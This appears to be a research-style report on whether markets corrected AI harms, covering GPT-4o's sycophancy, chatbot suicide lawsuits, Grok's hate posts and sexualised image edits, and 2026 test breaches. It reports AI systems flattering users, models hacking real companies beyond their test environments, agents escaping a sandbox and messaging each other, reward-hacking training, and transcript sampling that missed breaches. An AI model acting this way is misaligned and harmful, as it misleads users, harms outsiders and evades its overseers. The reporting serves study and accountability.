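People prefer AI models that follow their instructions, but they also tend to prefer models that agree with them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users and praising them whether or not they deserve it. Many people enjoy a sycophantic chatbot, whereas no airline wanted the faulty software in the 737 MAX and no driver wanted an airbag that might burst. A developer that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose users to a competitor.

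### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

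The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests. The small number of users who were given it also seemed to like it, judging by how their reactions compared with those of people using the old version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test before release measured it. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it went with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

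Within two days people were posting screenshots in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to invite volunteers to try some models early, and to announce even small updates. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if user tests looked good.

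Carmakers can take years to repair a defect in millions of cars. OpenAI replaced a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in about a day and at little cost, because it still had the old version. But user ratings had helped cause the problem, and users in the trial had approved of the result. OpenAI changed its mind because of the reaction after release. One likely reason this reaction differed from the trial is that people who receive a compliment cannot see that everyone else is getting the same one until they compare screenshots.

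### The protests when GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested within hours. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, while others complained about shorter answers or disrupted work. About a day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. The following week OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

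The customers got what they asked for faster than buyers of most products do. If they wanted flattery, the market was rewarding the feature that OpenAI had apologised for in May. But they were not asking for the version withdrawn in April, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides tone. The protesters may also have been a small group. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, since free users could not choose it.

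The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users who tried the April version before its release were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and that the company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The researchers first gave 11 models from seven developers questions about personal problems. The models approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the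 wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then measured how such answers affect the people who read them, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of the Reddit posts. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot either supported or criticised them.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, second experiment (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
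|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 62% higher with the flattering answer | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had received the flattering answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Yet people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the experiment with real quarrels, they were 13 per cent more willing to use the flattering chatbot again.

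These comparisons probably overstate the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was harsh. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may simply have disliked being scolded. They also only said they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

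*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a flattering chatbot, a challenging one and a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. They didn't know which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. But 45 per cent chose a different style, so a developer with a more candid chatbot would have customers too.

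In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up a little less satisfied with their real social life than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user would not notice an effect this small. The flattering chatbot's users spent no less time with other people, but by the end they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

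A developer needs to know whether users would punish it for making its ordinary product less agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 398 people one of four versions of an OpenAI model to discuss politics with or to comment on their writing. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, one flattered mildly and one flattered heavily. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions. The version that put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the heavy flatterer 8.7 per cent.

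Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one. If that holds generally, a developer could lose by removing flattery from today's models but wouldn't gain by adding more. Competition would then keep sycophancy at about its present level.

Users also have trouble recognising the defect. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. Someone who loses a friend after never apologising is also unlikely to blame the chatbot, so its advice is partly a credence good.

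User ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of openly published models. It rose between the first stage and the last, but training on people's preferences between answers added little. Emotional validation and reluctance to disagree jumped earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Much of the problem might therefore remain if a developer stopped using thumbs-up data. The finding does not contradict OpenAI's account of April 2025, which concerned one added signal in a different model.

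### The lawsuits

The most serious accusations concern users who died. These accusations are easy to misreport, because a complaint gives only one side's claims, defendants who settle usually don't admit wrongdoing, and a judge who lets a case continue has not decided that the claims are true.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that they had designed the product to make children dependent on it, and that it had engaged her son in sexual conversations and failed to get him help. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected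 speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. According to Orlins, in the campaigning newsletter *Objection*, the complaint states that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid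 asking for advice about suicide, and said his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. If his parents are right, the fault lay in the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*), and a man with bipolar disorder sued the next month (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The state of Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October 2026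 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits. One is over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and never warned them, although he had asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). The claims in all these suits are allegations.

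Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is difficult because, as with the harms of leaded petrol, many cases would occur without the product. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen extra deaths would not show up in any statistics. Unlike the parents of lead-poisoned children, however, plaintiffs have a written record of what the chatbot told the victim.

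### What the companies changed, and when

Character.AI and OpenAI added protections soon after families sued them. Meta, which offers chatbot characters on Instagram and its other services, acted after a press report.

| Date | Company | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Messages directing suicidal users to a helpline, and stricter filters for minors | The Garcia suit, the same week |
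| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers | A suit by two Texas families, days earlier |
| August 2025 | Meta | Chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | A Reuters report, two weeks earlier, on rules that had allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a child seems in acute distress | The Raine suit, five weeks earlier |
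| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates a user's age and applies teenage settings | OpenAI had promised it in September |
| January 2026 | Meta | Teenagers lose access to its chatbot characters | A trial over child safety was about to open in New Mexico |

Some of these protections are weaker than they sound. OpenAI's alerts reach a parent only if the parent and child have linked their accounts. Thubron notes that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month later.

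The Garcia suit was front-page news in October 2024. After that, every developer had reason to know that a lonely teenager might confide in a chatbot for months, and that a company could be sued if he died. Raine died less than six months later. OpenAI introduced parental controls eleven months after the Garcia suit, when it had been sued itself. Google was a defendant in the Garcia case, but in 2025 it opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 with their parents' consent. OpenAI may have thought that a homework assistant had little in common with a service for talking to invented characters. If so, it misunderstood how its own customers used ChatGPT. In its account of the April update, it admitted that even a year before, it had not seen people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice on this scale.

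Anthropic, by contrast, had barred under-18s from its Claude chatbot from the start. In December 2025 it described a system that detects users at risk of suicide and shows them where to get help. But an age limit costs little for a company that sells mainly to businesses, and it works only if people are honest about their age.

Other developers moved much faster after the Raine suit, but learning is not the only explanation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. In October California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots, from January 2026, to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Companies under the same pressure would have changed at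 the same time even if none had studied another's mistakes.

### Whether models became less sycophantic

If developers learned from OpenAI's failure, newer models should flatter people less. OpenAI's own newer models did, at least at first. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply.

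Chatbots across the industry show little sign of becoming less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured many models and plotted the results against their release dates. Every model gave users more reasons for what they wanted to do than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance. Naveed and Fain's results would lead one to expect a steady level like this.

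One good release is little evidence that a developer's later models will be as good. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The third generation was less sycophantic than the second, but no better than the first.

Reducing sycophancy can also have side effects. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark designed not to penalise empathy, tested eight models from seven developers, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. When instructed to be factual, every model broke fewer of the benchmark's rules against sycophancy but more of some other rules. A developer that failed to reduce sycophancy may therefore have been trying to avoid making its chatbot cold rather than to increase engagement.

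Customers who wanted the least sycophantic chatbot would struggle to find it, because even specialists cannot yet reliably say which one it is. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* repeated another group's test of GPT-5 less than two months later, using the version sold to programmers, and got the opposite result. A developer that made its chatbot less sycophantic would therefore get little credit for it.

### Did exposure correct the products?

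One can read these events as a success for the market. Users noticed an overly flattering chatbot within a weekend, and OpenAI withdrew it. Families sued, as the market argument predicts, and the companies added protections within weeks. The best evidence for this view is Character.AI's changes in 2024, which followed two lawsuits and came before the federal inquiry and the California law.

On the other reading, users rewarded the harmful feature and the pressure to correct it came from outside the market. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users to 800 million between April and October 2025, a period that included the flattery scandal and the Raine suit. In August, the most vocal customers wanted the agreeable model back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and call for regulators to require sycophancy tests before release.

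The evidence favours the second reading for teenagers, with an important exception for the courts. No company appears to have protected minors because it was losing customers. Lawsuits and press reports brought the first changes, but Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors only after regulators and legislators had also become involved, more than a year after Garcia sued. Even then it gave up only a small part of its business, since by its own estimate less than a tenth of its users were under 18. With adults, OpenAI acted quickly in April 2025 because the flattery had become ridiculous enough for users to complain. Users don't complain in the same way about the milder flattery that remains, and hardly anyone could sue because a chatbot's flattery had kept them from apologising to someone.

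## Grok and harm to people who are not customers

A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts publicly on Musk's social network X and can edit photographs that users send it. In July 2025 it published antisemitic abuse, and around the turn of 2026 it undressed women and children in photographs when strangers asked it to. Both harms were externalities, but they should otherwise have been easy for a market to punish, because they appeared within hours, anyone on X could see them, and nobody doubted which company's product was responsible. Grok is therefore a fairly clean test of what happens when harm is prompt and traceable but does not fall on the buyer.

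### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI began deleting the posts that day and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. xAI apologised on 12 July. In the statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, saying outdated code had made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. There is no reliable count of what Grok published.

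Two days after the apology, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI had also joined the list of suppliers from which federal agencies can buy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received defence contracts with the same ceiling, so xAI's terms were apparently no worse than theirs. But officials had probably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, and the department may spend less than the ceiling. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award, and the European Commission asked X for information about the antisemitic posts.

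### The edited photographs

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a tool for altering real photographs, according to a story carried by Newswav. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users began asking for similar pictures of other people, including many women they did not know.

There are three estimates of the scale:

- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.
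- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. About 23,000 of these showed children (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).
- AI Forensics, a European research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, as Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports.

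The Center's total includes people in swimwear or underwear, so it does not measure how many images were illegal or made without consent. Its figure for children is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 18,500 and 27,500, and software often misjudges age. These limits do not change the conclusion that Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale.

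X first put the responsibility on users, warning that it would punish anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Musk answered some public criticism with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. On 9 January X limited the tool to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing real people. These restrictions came 16 days after the launch, whereas the July fault had lasted 16 hours. xAI lost nothing by removing the antisemitic posts, because nobody was paying for them, but the image tool was popular.

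The restrictions of 14 January did not solve the problem. Just after they took effect, Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of their first 55 requests.

### What users and advertisers did

Grok grew faster during the scandal. Most of the evidence comes from companies that estimate app use from samples, and their figures do not agree closely.

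| Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States | 12.0% | 15.2% | Apptopia |
| Downloads per day | About 500,000 late in the month | Nearly 1 million early in the month | Apptopia |
| Downloads in the month | About 11 million | About 16 million | Similarweb |
| Monthly users | About 47 million | Just over 60 million | Similarweb |

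VKTR reports the Apptopia figures and notes that the jump in downloads coincided with news of the undressed images. The Similarweb figures come from Aigazine, a weaker source. It also reports that January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, so some of the new users would have come anyway. Others may have been curious about a product in the headlines, and nobody has shown how many came to make such images. But there is no sign that large numbers of people left in disgust.

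The July episode had not stopped Grok's growth either. Apptopia put its American share at only 1.6 per cent in January 2025. Any short-term loss in July would be hard to see because xAI released a much better model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

Paying customers also stayed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and had to publish its figures when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. The average quarterly rise in 2025 was about $91 million. Some of the 2026 increase may have come from people subscribing to use the image tool, which X limited to subscribers on 9 January. The figures do not separate Grok from X, which had more than twice as many subscribers as Grok.

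Advertisers are the group most likely to have cost X money over the images. X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, after rising in 2025. SpaceX called the fall temporary and attributed it to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. That may be true, but sales would also have fallen if brands had quietly left to avoid appearing beside the images. Even if the images caused the whole fall, the growth in subscriptions more than made up for it.

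### App stores and investors

Apple and Google could have quickly cut Grok off from most new mobile users by removing it from their app stores. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that American lawmakers asked them to remove both Grok and X, but the apps stayed. That month, Grok entered the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's store for the first time, with an estimated 7 million downloads, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*. Both companies take a commission on many subscriptions sold through their stores. They also had a legal reason to hesitate, because Google makes a competing chatbot and xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT.

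Investors were no harsher. On 6 January 2026, while users were still generating the images freely, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors must have agreed to most of the terms earlier, but the scandal evidently did not make them withdraw. The merger with SpaceX four weeks later valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, but this is poor evidence of what outsiders thought because Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at $135, and they were worth about $150 in October, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026).

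Buyers of those shares knew about the images. SpaceX had warned them that official inquiries could close some markets to it, and already had. It had also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok. That is a large sum for a chatbot business but about 0.04 per cent of the value set at the merger. Investors who wanted a share in rockets and satellite internet had to buy Grok too, so the share price is weak evidence of how they judged Grok.

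### Whether business buyers stayed away

The market argument is stronger when the customers are businesses. A bank will be embarrassed if the chatbot on its website praises Hitler, even if the person insulted has no account there. In Tsoy's model, such a firm bears the cost of an accident and will therefore pay for safety. Business customers can thus make the developer bear some of the cost of harm to strangers, which individual subscribers have little reason to do.

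Two large organisations seem to have hesitated after July 2025. In August, Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, had dropped xAI from a planned announcement of cheap AI for every federal agency because of the posts. Microsoft, which resells Grok through its cloud service, first tested Grok 4 privately with selected customers, and The Verge linked its caution to the same episode. But both delays were short. By the end of September, the government had agreed to supply Grok to its agencies for 42 cents each, and Microsoft was offering Grok 4 generally. On 12 January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, the US defence secretary announced that Grok would operate on the Pentagon's networks.

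Private companies bought much more from xAI's competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 per cent of business spending on access to language models. Safety may be one reason, but xAI also began selling to businesses later than those three did. Companies such as Meta and Mistral had small shares too, although they had published nothing like the July posts. A survey asking buyers why they had rejected Grok would be better evidence, but none seems to exist.

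Later figures do not settle the question, because SpaceX, which owns Grok, gave no separate amount for it. SpaceX credited part of its AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to wider use of Grok by businesses and consumers, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) explains that most of this revenue comes from renting out data centres to customers that include Anthropic and Google, which compete with Grok.

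### A lesson that other developers had learned

xAI could have known before the events of January 2026 that people would use an image generator to undress others. Software for doing so had been spreading since 2017. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, some apparently made with a Microsoft tool, reached millions of people on X itself, and Microsoft tightened the tool within days. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge found that the "spicy" mode of xAI's own video generator produced topless clips of Swift without being asked for nudity. The British government announced a ban on undressing apps in December 2025, shortly before X released its new feature.

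Most large developers were already trying to block such requests. When the Reuters reporters who tested Grok gave similar prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. Wired had reported in December that users were getting around ChatGPT's and Gemini's limits to put women in bikinis. Still, these companies had adopted restrictions before any law specifically required them. They sell to businesses, schools and families, and probably expected a scandal to cost them more than the feature would earn. This is some of the best evidence in AI that the market can protect people who are not customers.

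The same restrictions created an opportunity for a company that did not want them, because if every major chatbot refuses a request that some people will pay for, the first to accept it gets all of those customers. When most of an industry learns from a mistake, a firm that ignores the lesson can therefore gain more. Musk had marketed Grok as less filtered than its competitors, and xAI's image tools included a mode named for explicit content. SpaceX later told investors that this mode carried "heightened risks", including exploitative imagery, so by then at least the company was knowingly taking the risk.

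xAI also had few people whose job was to object. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. She argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also links to a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. No court has decided whether he did.

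Grok's competitors did not clearly win customers by being stricter, and users evidently chose for other reasons. Gemini's share of the American app market rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while Grok's rose almost tenfold. ChatGPT lost share, although it also refused these requests.

### Inquiries, blocks and new bans

Governments acted within days. On 5 January the European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demanded an explanation. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to reply, and on that day X limited the tool to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and X announced its technical restrictions two days later. Since usage was rising throughout, official pressure explains these changes much better than lost customers do. Some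 countries lifted their blocks once xAI had added safeguards, so a block penalized the company quickly and gave it a way to end the penalty.

The formal inquiries have been far slower. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading design and a lack of openness about advertising and data. Authorities in Ireland, France, Canada, Brazil and California also opened investigations.

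The European case concerns the duty of very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and again before adding a feature that could greatly change those risks. Vergnolle found that X's three published assessments never considered Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X a low risk. A company that writes its own risk assessment can leave out the product most likely to cause harm, unless a regulator checks.

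The scandal also led the European Union to agree in May 2026 to ban AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers both systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A company can therefore break the law by selling a general chatbot such as Grok without those measures, and the authorities need not prove that the company wanted anyone to misuse it.

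Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX would take in about $58 billion a year. If regulators based a fine on the whole company's turnover, it could reach about $4 billion, eight times what SpaceX set aside for litigation.

The threat works only if authorities enforce it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites research by a German think tank that found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still available on the first day of the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. A website that sells only this service can reopen under another name, and it has less to lose than a large company such as SpaceX, which has other business in Europe.

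## The 2026 test breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

Within hours, anyone on X could see what Grok had done. In 2026, models from four other developers broke into the computer systems of real companies that had not agreed to take part in safety tests. For months hardly anyone knew about these break-ins, including the developers.

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, because criminals may later want to use it for hacking. In a typical test, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of information in an imitation company network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that normally stop it from helping hackers. Safety therefore depends largely on keeping the evaluation environment, the computer system where the test runs, disconnected from the outside world.

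All four developers used test environments built by the same contractor, Irregular. It is a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees and one of the few specialists in this work, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Some of its tests had an open internet connection, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none.

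### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. In one test, the imitation company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the imitation, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude then got further into that company's systems. In a third test, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

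Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. One company shared its name with the fictional company in the test, and Gemini came across the other two while searching for that name. Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, cite a report that the model also altered the company's systems. OpenAI blamed its breaches in Irregular's tests on the open connection.

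OpenAI's larger breach happened in its own test environment. Its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

### Who knew, and when

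| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in a test |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July |
| May | Gemini broke into three companies' systems |
| 5–12 May | OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other |
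| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility for it |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to search its records and stopped its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and began to contact the three affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular told the developers concerned |
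| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed its case |
| By 7 August | OpenAI had confirmed its cases in Irregular's tests |
| 14 August | Irregular published its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed the January incident |
| 11 September | OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident after outside researchers had exposed it |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its cases after a press inquiry |

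### How one disclosure led to another

Anthropic found its own fault three days after OpenAI's announcement, which is remarkably fast compared with the eleven months between the first big lawsuit against Character.AI and OpenAI's parental controls. The speed is more remarkable because the two faults were different. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, whereas Claude had used internet access that had been left open. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records for whether any model had reached the internet during a test.

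Anthropic could also answer that question quickly because it had kept its test transcripts and could use AI to search 141,006 of them within about a day. A developer without such records might have seen reason to worry in the same announcement but been unable to answer the question.

Meta said that it then learned of its case from Irregular, the shared contractor. Irregular told another customer within days, which Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do in the 13 months before Three Mile Island, though Irregular probably also expected its other customers to read Anthropic's announcement.

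After July, Anthropic used the details OpenAI had published to build a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating. In the simulations, this model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that flawed training tasks can make a model willing to do harm to finish a job. OpenAI had suspected something similar about its own training, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

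METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also scanned its past tests and found no evidence that an agent had hacked a third party (METR (2026)).

### Why the breaches went unnoticed

The July search found a breach in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says the rate was below one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and that problems usually started after hundreds of steps. The record of a hacking test is also full of hacking, so an attack on a real company looks much like the rest of it.

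Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a developer samples 1 per cent of its transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of six bad runs is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent sample the chance is 47 per cent, and the reviewer still has to recognise what happened.

The victims were no better placed to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. People who don't know that somebody has harmed them cannot sue or complain to a regulator. The chance that anyone would trace the harm to Anthropic, q in Klein and Leffler's model, was close to zero until Anthropic checked for intrusions. Anthropic had little market incentive to check before OpenAI's announcement.

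In a report published on 9 September, Anthropic said that search had missed some transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR, an outside investigator. They contained the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

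### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The instructions said there was no internet access, and the models wrote in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking must be part of the exercise.

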